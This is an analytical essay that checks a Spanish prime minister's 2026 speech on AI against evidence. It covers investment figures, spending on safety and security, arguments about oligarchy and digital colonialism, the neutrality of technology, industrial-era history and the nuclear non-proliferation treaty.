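The other large omission is what big companies spend on their own data centres. When Microsoft pays for one out of its profits, the 286 billion doesn't include that money because it isn't an investment in an AI company. Pilz and colleagues cite plans by Microsoft to spend 80 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025, and by Amazon's cloud business to spend more than 100 billion. Adding those two sums would raise the American total to about 466 billion, or 23 times Europe's 20 billion.

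That comparison is too harsh on Europe, since the two companies build worldwide and spend some of the money on European sites. It also involves some double counting. If investors give OpenAI a billion dollars and OpenAI spends it renting Microsoft's servers, the same billion can help pay for Microsoft's next data centre and be counted twice.

China's large companies build data centres too. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly 18 billion dollars a year. Adding this to the Chinese total, and Microsoft's and Amazon's plans to the American total, gives an American-to-Chinese ratio of a little under 10 to 1, including public money. This ratio is only rough because many other companies are missing on both sides. Including data-centre spending seems to leave the American lead over China about the same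 as it was when public money was counted, and it widens the lead over Europe.

American companies lead Chinese ones by less in model performance than in income. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points in the performance comparison that Quartz took from Stanford's report. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The figures support Sánchez if he meant that American companies have most of the money and computing power, but they are weaker evidence that nobody else can build a good model.

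### Seventeen per cent of Spain's GDP

Sánchez said that 286 billion dollars is 17% of Spain's GDP. That would put Spain's GDP at about 1,680 billion dollars (286 ÷ 0.17), or anywhere from 1,634 to 1,733 billion allowing for rounding in the 17%.

Spain's GDP in 2025 was roughly 1,690 billion euros, not dollars, according to its national accounts. The euro was worth about 1.13 dollars on average that year, by the European Central Bank's reference rates, so Spain's GDP was about 1,910 billion dollars. The correct percentage is therefore 286 ÷ 1,910, or 15%. The 17% figure would be right only if the euro had been worth less than about 1.03 dollars.

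The arithmetic can't show which of two mistakes produced the 17% figure. The more obvious one is dividing dollars by euros, since 286 ÷ 1,690 is 16.9%. The more innocent one is using Spain's GDP for 2024, which was about 1,590 billion euros, or 1,720 billion dollars at that year's exchange rate; 286 ÷ 1,720 is 16.6%, which also rounds to 17%. A speechwriter who looked up Spain's GDP in dollars in April 2026 could easily have found the 2024 figure, because international databases take a while to add the latest year.

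Either way, the error is two percentage points and doesn't affect the argument. The comparison is only there to give a Spanish audience a sense of scale. The same 286 billion dollars sounds much less alarming as a share of US GDP, at a little under 1%.

### How much went to "seguridad"

Sánchez's guess that only a tiny part of this money went to "seguridad" is hard to test, partly because the Spanish word can mean either safety or security. Here, safety means keeping an AI system from doing harm through its own errors or behaviour, and security means protecting the system and everyone else from attackers.

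The rest of the phrase is also ambiguous. Sánchez spoke of "seguridad frente al desarrollo de la Inteligencia Artificial", and "frente a" can mean "against" or "compared with". In the official English version, he asks how much went into "security to protect against artificial intelligence developments". But he was asking how one sum of money had been divided, so he more likely meant safety compared with development. AI safety researchers often complain about this split, which is easier to check than the English version suggests.

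The claim about safety spending still can't be checked exactly. Investors buy a share of a company, and the company decides how to spend the money. The leading developers don't publish safety budgets that outsiders can compare. Much safety work also has a commercial purpose. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could record the cost as either safety or product development.

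One way to estimate spending on AI safety is to count the people who work on it. In September 2025, the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. If each cost 500,000 dollars a year, including computing, the total would be 550 million dollars, or about 0.2% of 286 billion. The 500,000 dollar figure is a generous guess for charities and universities and perhaps a low one for the big companies.

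Government spending makes little difference to this. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies in the field, has had a budget of about 66 million pounds a year, or about 0.03% of the American investment. Strictly speaking, public spending shouldn't count, because Sánchez asked about the investors' money. Taxpayers and charities fund a good part of the world's safety research.

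The estimate could be several times too low. It relies on the organisations McAleese knew about, and it probably misses many people inside large companies who filter harmful content, test models before release or monitor them afterwards. Computing could also cost far more than salaries. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, though it disbanded the team within a year. If several companies devoted that share of their chips to safety, the cost would run into billions.

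Safety spending would have to be 2.9 billion dollars, about five times the estimate, to reach even 1% of the 286 billion. It could be that high if safety includes everything the companies do to make their models behave as intended. If safety means only research into how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, spending that much is unlikely and Sánchez's guess was probably right.

If he meant security, the answer is even less certain. The nearest category in the OECD's venture capital data is government, defence and security. Start-ups in that category received $7.8 billion, or 1.3%, of the $598 billion invested in American AI start-ups from 2012 to 2024. But the category includes companies that sell AI to armies, so some of the money funds the use of AI in war that Sánchez had warned about at the start of his speech.

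## The argument from concentration to oligarchy and colonialism

Sánchez drew two conclusions from his figures: an oligarchy is forming, and a silent colonialism has reached Europe. In the Spanish transcript he gets there within three sentences and says "por tanto" ("therefore") three times on the way. He says it often, sometimes as filler, but here it does mark the steps of an argument. The official English version keeps only one of the three, as "so", and the passage reads more like a list of assertions. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

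1. A few companies, all from one country, hold most of the capacity to build and run AI.
2. Technology is power, so these companies hold concentrated power.
3. They use that power only in their own interests, and nobody can make them do otherwise.
4. An oligarchy is therefore forming.
5. Its power extends to other countries, including European ones, which have no say in it.
6. This is a silent colonialism.

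Sánchez mentioned colonialism before oligarchy, presumably because he was answering an earlier speaker. But a company without power can't colonise anyone, so the question of power comes first. The figures are evidence only for the first step of the argument, concentration. They don't measure whose interests the companies serve or who can overrule them.

### When capacity becomes power

"Technology is power" is obviously true if it means that technology lets its owner do things, but the argument needs it to mean that technology lets its owner make other people do things. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Owning a million chips doesn't by itself give anyone this kind of power over other people.

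The sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) treats A's power over B as equal to B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A supplies, and shrinks as B finds it elsewhere.

By this measure, a Spanish insurer that uses an American model to summarise claims depends little on the model's developer. It can usually switch to a rival's model or a free Chinese one, so the developer can't demand much. If the same insurer keeps ten years of records and software in one company's cloud, leaving might cost more than accepting several price rises. Sánchez's inference from capacity to power is therefore sound for clouds and the chips they run on, but weak for models.

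Even then, a cloud provider that can raise its prices has market power, which competition authorities routinely deal with. The owners would form an oligarchy only if they could use their position to influence the state.

### From "tech caste" to "oligarchy"

Sánchez had been accusing technology owners of this for over a year. On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, he said in Madrid that a Silicon Valley "tecnocasta" (tech caste) was trying to control public debate and government action across the West through social networks. La Moncloa's *Democracy is neither 'one euro, one vote', nor 'one tweet, one vote'* (2025) garbles the word as "technocast". The term "oligarchy" was already in circulation. A few days earlier, Joe Biden had warned in his farewell address that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America". KALW's *'Oligarchy' is being used more to describe American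 society* (2025) replays the passage.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January, Sánchez called the caste "techno-billionaires". The transcript, *Intervención del Presidente de Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el "Key Speech"* (2025), contains the clearest version of his theory, which is that these men are "no longer satisfied with holding nearly total economic power" and now want political power too. As proof, he said that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had admitted in an interview that tech billionaires want to overthrow democracy. This is poor evidence. Thiel's sentence comes from a 2009 essay, *The Education of a Libertarian*, in which he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy to be compatible. He was speaking only for himself, and he proposed escaping from politics, for instance to settlements at sea.

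The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, called Sánchez's view of the platforms' owners cynical in *Spanish PM Proposes Cracking Down on Digital Freedoms to Protect Democracy* (2025) and noted the irony of going to Davos to attack the power of elites. Sánchez kept up his criticism on 5 February, describing a race in which the "technocaste" had joined forces with authoritarian powers, according to *Pedro Sánchez advances new initiatives* (2025) from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

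"Oligarch" became his usual word a year later, in February 2026, when he announced a ban on social media for under-16s and Elon Musk and Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, attacked him for it. Reuters' *Spain's Sanchez* (2026) reported that he accused "tech oligarchs" of spreading lies about Spain. The Diplomat in Spain's *Sánchez responds to Musk and Durov* (2026) quotes his more colourful reply, "Let the techno-oligarchs bark, Sancho", which plays on a line that people wrongly attribute to *Don Quixote*.

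At a press conference in New Delhi on 18 February, Sánchez called Musk "este tecnoligarca" and complained of magnates who think the world is theirs (*Comparecencia ante los medios de comunicación del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez*, 2026). Speaking to other leaders at the AI summit the next day, he dropped the insult and asked for AI "in the general interest, not in the hands of a few". In Barcelona on 1 March, he asked his audience's permission to say "oligarcas tecnológicos" (*Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno en la apertura*, 2026). The word spread in his party's circles, as an April essay in the magazine Temas (2026) shows. *Spain Prime Minister Speaks on Future of AI, Corruption at IOP Forum* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that he was still warning of tech oligarchs at Harvard in September.

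Between Davos and the Madrid speech, the accusation shifted from men who own social networks to companies that sell AI, and the evidence for the first doesn't fully apply to the second. Musk and his company X openly supported the far-right AfD in Germany's 2025 election, and Durov sent Telegram users a message against Sánchez's plans, which Ara called a gesture of political pressure. Both men could do this because they own networks that reach millions of voters. Companies that rent out servers have no such networks, though Google and Meta own large ones and Musk also has an AI company.

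The word "colonialism" doesn't appear in Sánchez's Davos, Barcelona or New Delhi summit speeches, which fits the signs that he picked it up at the panel meeting.

### What political scientists mean by oligarchy

Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, objects to defining oligarchy only as a few people having more power than the rest, because every parliament would then be an oligarchy. He goes back to Aristotle's definition, rule by the wealthy. Müller considers Jeffrey Winters, of Northwestern University, the most astute social scientist working on the subject.

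Winters defines oligarchs as people who control enormous material resources that they can use to defend or increase their own wealth or position. He defines oligarchy as "the politics of wealth defense by materially endowed actors" (quoted in La Vie des idées' *Billionaires Oligarchy within*). An elected leader or a famous preacher may be just as powerful, but other people gave them that power and can take it back. Winters says in Revista Foro's *Beyond Elites* (2025) that nobody voted for oligarchs and that they answer only to themselves. Sánchez's description of an oligarchy that answers to its own exclusive interests is very close to this.

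His five companies don't fit the definition, however, because oligarchs are people and "never corporations", as In These Times' *Oligarchy in the U.S.A* puts it. Sánchez named no firms, but if he meant the five with the most computing power, some of their owners fit better. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half at Google's parent company, and Larry Ellison owns around 40% of Oracle. But Jeff Bezos has less than a tenth of Amazon, and Microsoft has no dominant owner and is run by very well-paid employees.

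A deeper problem with using Winters to support Sánchez is that *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011) argues that American oligarchs have a near-veto over threats to concentrated wealth but are as divided as everyone else on every other issue. Winters's main example is tax. In 1894, Congress taxed the incomes of roughly the richest 0.1%, and the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. A constitutional amendment in 1913 made the tax possible again. Rich people then fought it by hiring lawyers, lobbying and refusing to file returns, until Congress cut their rates in the 1920s and moved much of the burden to the merely well-off. Each had the same interest and enough money to pursue it alone, so they didn't need to conspire.

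Someone could accept everything Winters says about oligarchy and still deny that oligarchs set the course of AI. A company's decisions about how carefully to test a model, or whether to sell to the army, aren't questions of wealth defence in the way an income tax is. The best reply for Sánchez is probably that the oligarchs' fortunes consist largely of shares in technology companies, so a strict law on AI does threaten them. But in that case we would expect the owners to be united against such laws, and they are divided.

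Winters is cautious about treating technology as a special case. He told Democracy Now! in May 2026 that very few people control AI, that they are determined to make it profitable, and that this could lead to extreme inequality. But he called the technology billionaires only the most visible part of a much older structure, in a country he considers both a democracy and an oligarchy. On his account, the oligarchy that Sánchez saw being built has existed for a long time, and the technology billionaires are new members of it.

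A preprint, *Making Sense of Oligarchy* (2026), criticises his theory and proposes to study "oligarchic power" through its relationship with capitalism. Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) suggests how that relationship can work. Lindblom argued that governments depend on business to invest and create jobs, so they take its wishes into account even before anyone lobbies them. This would apply to companies as well as people, and to a Spanish government that wants data centres as much as to an American one.

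### Influence over governments and orders from them

People and companies with a stake in AI put large sums into politics in 2025 and 2026. Meta spent about 26 million dollars on US federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about 3 million each. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates opposed to strict AI rules. It reported raising 125 million dollars by the end of the year. In Brussels, technology companies were spending 151 million euros a year on lobbying, up by a third from two years earlier, according to a 2025 count by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

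Some of the influence was more direct. Trump appointed billionaires to the cabinet, seated technology leaders on the inauguration stage and put Musk in charge of a body meant to cut government spending, according to Michigan Public (2025). Musk had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election.

The tech industry's money had mixed results in Washington. Musk fell out with Trump in June 2025 over a tax and spending bill that ended subsidies for buyers of electric cars, and Congress passed it anyway. The industry also wanted the federal government to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from the same bill. In December, Trump gave the companies part of what they wanted with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

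The companies don't agree among themselves either. In February 2026, Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards against candidates backed by Brockman's money. A host of the podcast Keen On America argues on similar grounds that technology leaders are competing businessmen seeking influence, and that they turned to Trump in reaction to overregulation under Biden. His co-host replies that their wealth and influence make them an oligarchy whether or not they agree. On Winters's account of oligarchy the co-host is right, but Sánchez's argument requires a group that pulls AI in one direction.

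The American government often gives the companies orders, and this is the most awkward evidence for Sánchez's argument. He knew of one case, from February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Two days later, in Barcelona, Sánchez condemned a government's "coacciones inaceptables" ("unacceptable coercion") of a large American company and found it surprising that companies should have to tell governments where the limits are. Yet seven weeks later, in Madrid, he said that elected governments don't decide the course of AI.

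Stronger evidence against the oligarchy claim came after the speech. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its two most capable models off the market, and they didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes this as de facto licensing. A company that has to withdraw its best products on an official's order does not rule the country, although its rivals may have influence over that official.

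Oligarchs can also lose some fights and still be oligarchs. The evidence supports the view that a few very rich people have far more influence on American AI policy than voters do, and that the president can overrule any one of them. Sánchez was closer to the truth if he meant that no government outside the United States (and perhaps China) decides much about frontier AI. But for Europeans, the problem would then be the US government rather than the companies, which makes "oligarchy" less apt and "colonialism" more apt.

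### The theories behind "colonialism"

The historian Jürgen Osterhammel, in *Colonialism* (1997), describes colonialism in the ordinary sense as rule over an indigenous majority by foreign invaders who make the fundamental decisions about its life for the benefit of a distant metropolis and believe in their own superiority. No AI company does this, so anyone who applies the word to technology needs a wider sense of it. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, offered one in *Neo-Colonialism* (1965), arguing that a state can have every outward sign of sovereignty while outsiders direct its economy and, through it, its policy. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used "coloniality" to mean the ranking of peoples, work and knowledge that survived the end of colonial rule.

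Digital colonialism is the thesis that foreign control of a country's digital technology and data repeats features of colonial rule. Michael Kwet's *Digital colonialism* (2019), which uses South Africa as its case, is one of the fullest statements of it. Kwet starts with control of software, hardware and network connections, which he calls the architecture. American companies that own these can charge rent on everything that passes through them, as Uber does when it takes a share of each fare in Johannesburg. They also collect data on users, which American intelligence agencies can exploit too. Eventually people come to think that the American way of building technology is the only one. Kwet compares the system to colonial railways, which local people could ride but which the colonisers had laid out to carry raw materials to the ports.

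Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use the term "data colonialism" differently. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they argue that colonisers took land, resources and labour as if they were there for the taking, and that companies now do the same with human life by turning it into data. What people say, buy and search for becomes raw material. In their account, power is centred in both the United States and China rather than in a single colonising country, and companies appropriate data from Americans as well as Kenyans.

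Couldry and Mejias can easily include Europe among the colonised, but only because they include nearly everyone, even the United States. Kwet has one dominant country, as Sánchez does, but built the theory for poorer countries with a colonial past. Sánchez needed to combine Kwet's single dominant country with Couldry and Mejias's broader view of who is colonised.

Research on AI labour adds support for the word "colonialism". In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had paid for workers in Kenya to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, to train a filter to recognise them. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, received $12.50 for each hour, which it said had to cover all its costs. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, two of them researchers at DeepMind, treats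 such work as a continuation of colonial patterns. It also cites companies that test risky systems in countries with weak legal protection, as Cambridge Analytica did with its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria.

People can make the same complaint about data. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori, a language that British colonial schools once punished children for speaking. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, objected that outsiders had taken the language without asking. The broadcaster had spent years collecting recordings with its community's permission.

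These cases are linked to colonial history. Companies hire labellers in Kenya partly because many Kenyans speak English, a result of British rule. But low pay at the bottom of a supply chain is just as common in the clothing trade, and most people condemn that without calling it colonialism.

### Objections to the word

Critics most often object that nobody has been conquered. Couldry and Mejias agree, but ask readers to compare the function of colonialism instead of its form. In their view, its function was to seize resources on a scale that made a new economy possible, and force was only the means available in the sixteenth century. They add that nobody in 1520 could have foreseen everything that was coming. But if taking something valuable without fair payment is enough to count as colonialism, then much ordinary business counts too, and the word no longer describes what was special about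 colonies.

Defenders of the companies also say that users agree to the terms and benefit from the service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) provide evidence of the benefit. They found that the typical American user would want about 17,500 dollars to go without search engines for a year. Couldry and Mejias dispute that users really consent. They compare terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out to indigenous people from 1513, demanding obedience and threatening war and slavery if they refused. It was in Spanish, which hardly any of the listeners understood. The comparison is overdone, since someone who rejects Google's terms loses an email account and does not face war or slavery. But it is fair to doubt that people agree to much when they accept terms they haven't read.

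An experiment suggests a better way to put the point, which is that people can freely use a product and still wish that nobody did. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), asked American students how much money they would want to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average they asked for 59 dollars if their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid 28 dollars to have everyone leave, themselves included. It is unclear whether this holds for AI systems, since people use a chatbot mostly for its answers and lose little if their friends don't have it. A company whose competitors all adopt AI may be closer to the students' position.

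The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the word "colonialism" hides what colonial rule did to people. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang's *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012) made a related argument before anyone spoke much of data colonialism. It said that decolonisation means returning indigenous land and life, and that using the word for other good causes lets the descendants of settlers feel innocent without giving anything back. Couldry and Mejias reply that they don't intend a metaphor. They see one long history, in which the old violence still determines who does the worst work and whom automated systems harm most. That is a reasonable defence of using the word for Kenyan labellers, but it does little to justify using it for Spanish office workers with a Microsoft account.

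The objection applies with particular force to a Spanish prime minister, because Spain ruled much of the Americas for three centuries and held colonies in Africa until the 1970s. Yet Sánchez's use of "colonialism" seems to have drawn hardly any published comment on this ground. Critics could have pointed out that Mexico has asked Spain since 2019 to apologise for the conquest. In October 2025 Spain's foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, who attended the Madrid speech, acknowledged "pain and injustice" towards Mexico's indigenous peoples but did not apologise. Critics could also have mentioned Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that the UN still lists as awaiting decolonisation. In 2022, Sánchez backed Morocco's plan to keep it as an autonomous region. None of this makes the claim about AI false, but it is convenient for a former colonial power to say that it too is being colonised.

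### Europe as a colony or a customer

Europe is not a colony by Osterhammel's definition, because the EU writes its own laws on data, platforms and AI, and its courts apply them to American companies. In 2025 the European Commission fined Apple 500 million euros, Meta 200 million and X 120 million under EU digital laws.

Nkrumah's definition is harder to dismiss, because the United States has tried to influence those laws. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries with digital taxes and regulations that he considered unfair to American companies. That December, after the fine on X, Washington denied entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law on platforms. Agenda Pública's *Why is Musk attacking Sánchez?* (2026) argues that the real test of European autonomy is whether Europe can set limits on the companies that dominate the digital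 world. By that test, the United States has so far put pressure on Europe without dictating its laws.

If the AI supply chain is colonial, Europe is on both sides of it. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Nvidia depends on Europe too. But the United States has pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China, with considerable success, so Europe hasn't had full control even of its strongest source of leverage. European companies also use the models that Kenyan workers helped to make safe.

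"Dependence" describes this better. In *The Structure of Dependence* (1970), the Brazilian economist Theotonio dos Santos used the term for economies whose development is conditioned by the growth of another economy to which they are subject. He was writing about Latin America, but the idea doesn't require conquest or poverty. Synergy Research Group estimated that in 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of Europe's cloud market and European providers about 15%. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement, though he said it had never happened. A year later, Washington made Anthropic withdraw its models, and European customers had no say in the decision.

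"Dependence" lacks some of the anger of "colonialism", and it doesn't suggest that someone is doing this to Europe on purpose. Much of the dependence arose because European companies and governments bought American services that were good and cheap. Dependence also comes in degrees, and Emerson's account of it implies a remedy, which is to have alternative suppliers.

In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to a Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions. Microsoft said that it had never cut off services to the court itself. That autumn, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. Finding another email supplier is fairly easy, but Europe does not yet have an alternative supplier for the most advanced AI chips.

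## The claim that no technology is neutral

Sánchez said that "ninguna tecnología es neutral" ("no technology is neutral") because it depends on who controls the technology, how they regulate it and what they use it for. Alternative suppliers would change the first of these for the technology that Europe uses.

Sánchez's explanation works against his claim that no technology is neutral. If everything depends on what people do with a technology, the technology itself may well be neutral, and a better owner with better rules could put the same machine to good use. Philosophers call this the neutrality thesis, the view that a technology has no values of its own and is good or bad only through its use. Sánchez came close to stating it near the start of his speech, when he said that people can use "esa misma tecnología" ("that same technology") to save lives or to end them. In Spanish, "depende"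 needs no subject, so he did not have to say what depends on control, regulation and use.

### Pitt, Winner and the low bridges

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the neutrality thesis in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014), and Miller sets out his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* in order to refute it. Pitt holds that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, someone could find them there, and nobody can. A blueprint of an overpass gives its height and the depth of its roadbed, but nothing marks either number as a value. For Pitt, values are preferences that move people to act, so they belong to people rather than artefacts. He grants that engineers weigh cost against safety, but he thinks it is trivial to call technology "value-laden" on this ground because everyone who makes a decision does the same. He also objects that denying neutrality lets people blame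 machines for their own choices.

Pitt chose an overpass because of the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argued that a design can settle a political question before anyone uses the technology. Winner's best-known example is the roughly 200 low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, built by Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s on. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses made them too low for buses in order to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly had no cars, off the parkways and away from Jones Beach.

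The story about Moses's low bridges may be wrong. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the evidence for Moses's motive to two interviews that Caro held decades later. He also noted that American parkways almost never admitted buses, and that black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by other routes. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, the historian Thomas Campanella later compared the original 20 overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, and found Moses's substantially lower. This weakens the suggestion that Moses built as everyone else did, though it doesn't establish his motive. The low bridges could still have served a purpose despite the ban on buses, since a later government could lift a ban much more easily than raise 200 bridges.

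Winner also gives an example that doesn't depend on Moses. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II was fighting a union at his Chicago factory and spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled men could run. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost. He gave them up after three years, by which time he had broken the union.

The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed, is a better example for AI because apparently nobody meant any harm by it. Each machine cost more than 50,000 dollars, so it made sense only on a large farm, whatever the farmer's motives. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

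Miller replies to Pitt that people can find values in artefacts by asking why a feature is there. The bars that divide some city benches into single seats, for example, stop homeless people from lying down. Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if some value-laden function requires a physical feature that has no other reasonable justification. The benches meet this test, but the harvester seems not to, because saving growers five to seven dollars a ton is a reasonable justification. The test therefore misses the cases Winner thought mattered most, where a design harms people without anyone intending it.

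Miller's argument about durability is more convincing. Pitt thinks a value-laden design is no different from any other value-laden decision, but he points out that designs are unusually hard to reverse. The builders of the New York subway left no room for wheelchair users, and the city would now have to dig up much of it to let them in, whatever its current government believes about disability.

Pitt could still answer that the values belonged to the builders and that the subway only has consequences. By that point the disagreement is largely about words, though Miller thinks more is at stake, because engineers who believe tools are neutral can leave the moral questions to their customers. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he had exploited this attitude in his technicians. But Sánchez's argument requires only that a technology favour some people over others, whoever uses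 it later. Pitt has no strong reason to deny that, whether or not concrete can contain a value.

### Which reading suits Sánchez

The historian Melvin Kranzberg wrote in 1986 that technology "is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral". He meant that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their purpose, and that the same technology can have different results in different circumstances. In *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018), Eric Schatzberg complains that this is little more than the idea of unintended consequences. He prefers to treat technology as something people do rather than a collection of objects. On this view, technology is never free of values, because people act for ends they think good. This makes Kranzberg's law a stronger claim, but it locates the values in people rather than in the machine, as Pitt did.

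Sánchez's two sentences are consistent if he meant what Kranzberg meant. AI will have large effects, and what they are will depend on circumstances. This is true, but it gives nobody a reason to care who builds an AI system as long as the right people use it.

On the strongest reading, "who controls it" includes who designs it. The effects of AI then depend on control partly because developers decide, before there are any users, what a system will do well and for whom. This reading fits the rest of the speech. Sánchez began by asking who sets the course of AI, and later said that societies and governments didn't want merely to observe the technology but to "compartir el diseño de su arquitectura" (share in designing its architecture). He may not have had anything so exact in mind when he said "depende". The reading also creates a problem for him, because rules about how people may use AI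 would come too late to change some of its effects. Winner similarly argues that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and much less once they have spent money and formed habits around it.

### An example from language

The choice of languages in an AI model shows how this happens. Before training a language model, developers usually build a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into pieces called tokens. A common method is to find the strings of characters that occur most often in a large sample of text and give each its own token. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word becomes one token, while a word in a language that appears less often may be split into many.

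Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Developers commonly charge by the token and limit how many a model can process at once. Speakers of languages that need more tokens therefore pay more, wait longer and have to submit shorter documents. The surcharge doesn't depend on what they use the model for, so a school and a fraudster writing in the same language face the same one.

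The training text matters more than the tokeniser. By OpenAI's count, about 93% of the words in the text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, were English and less than 1% were Spanish. OpenAI's staff need not have had anything against Spanish. English was the easiest language to collect, so under Miller's test the company would probably not be at fault. Winner would say that the developers had given English speakers an unfair advantage. Pitt would say that the staff valued text that was plentiful and easy to collect, and that the model contains only numbers. He would be right about the numbers, but a Spanish speaker would still be using a model trained mostly on English.

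A language's share of the training text is only a rough guide to a model's ability in it, because models carry over much of what they learn in one language to others. GPT-3, for example, could write passable Spanish. The disadvantage is greater for languages with little text online, but developers can reduce it in ways that a law on the use of chatbots could not. The new tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in May 2024 cut a sample sentence in Gujarati from 145 tokens to 33. When the publicly funded Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its Salamandra models, it doubled the weight of text in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician and halved the weight of English.

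### Steam, wages and child labour

Sánchez also supported his claim with history, starting with the steam engine. The steam engine was only partly responsible for the industrial revolution and its harms. Nicholas Crafts (2004) calculated that it added very little to British productivity growth before 1830. Children were working in water-powered cotton mills before most mills had steam engines. Many others worked on farms and in small workshops, as Jane Humphries showed from more than 600 working-class autobiographies in *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010).

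One part of factory life did come from the machinery. Winner cites an 1872 essay by Friedrich Engels, who argued that cotton workers would have to keep regular hours even after a socialist revolution, because "the authority of the steam" fixed the timing of the work. But while the engine required everyone to start at the same time, owners, parents and Parliament decided that the workday could last 13 hours and that workers could be eight years old.

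Economic historians broadly agree with Sánchez that there was a delay before workers gained much. Robert Allen (2009) found that British output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated. Charles Feinstein (1998) estimated that the average working-class standard of living improved by less than 15% from the 1780s to the 1850s. Gregory Clark (2005) is more optimistic about wages in this period. Few historians doubt that wages rose strongly later in the century.

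They disagree more about why wages rose. Allen gives a mostly economic explanation, in which high profits paid for investment and wages grew along with productivity once enough capital had built up. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), are closer to Sánchez, who credited society. They argue that workers shared in the gains because they won political power and because later technologies, such as railways, created new kinds of jobs.

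The evidence on child labour is mixed too. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited older children's hours and created inspectors to enforce these rules. Clark Nardinelli (1980) argued that child labour in textiles was already declining because of better machines and rising family incomes, and that the law only sped up the decline.

For much of the period, the unions, companies, parliaments and governments that Sánchez credits were opponents, though he lists them as if they had worked together. The British Parliament banned workers' unions in 1799 and didn't repeal the ban until 1824, and in 1812 it made breaking certain textile machines punishable by death. Public authorities eventually helped spread the benefits of industry, after decades of protecting the people who already had them.

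### The treaty that expired

Sánchez said that governments and scientists had limited the use of nuclear energy, but that "se ha superado ese tratado de no proliferación de armamento nuclear". "Superado" can mean exceeded, overcome or left behind. In the official English version, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty "has now expired", which is false. The treaty has been in force since 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons, commits them to pursue disarmament and forbids its other members to acquire any. A country can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, but the treaty continues for the rest.

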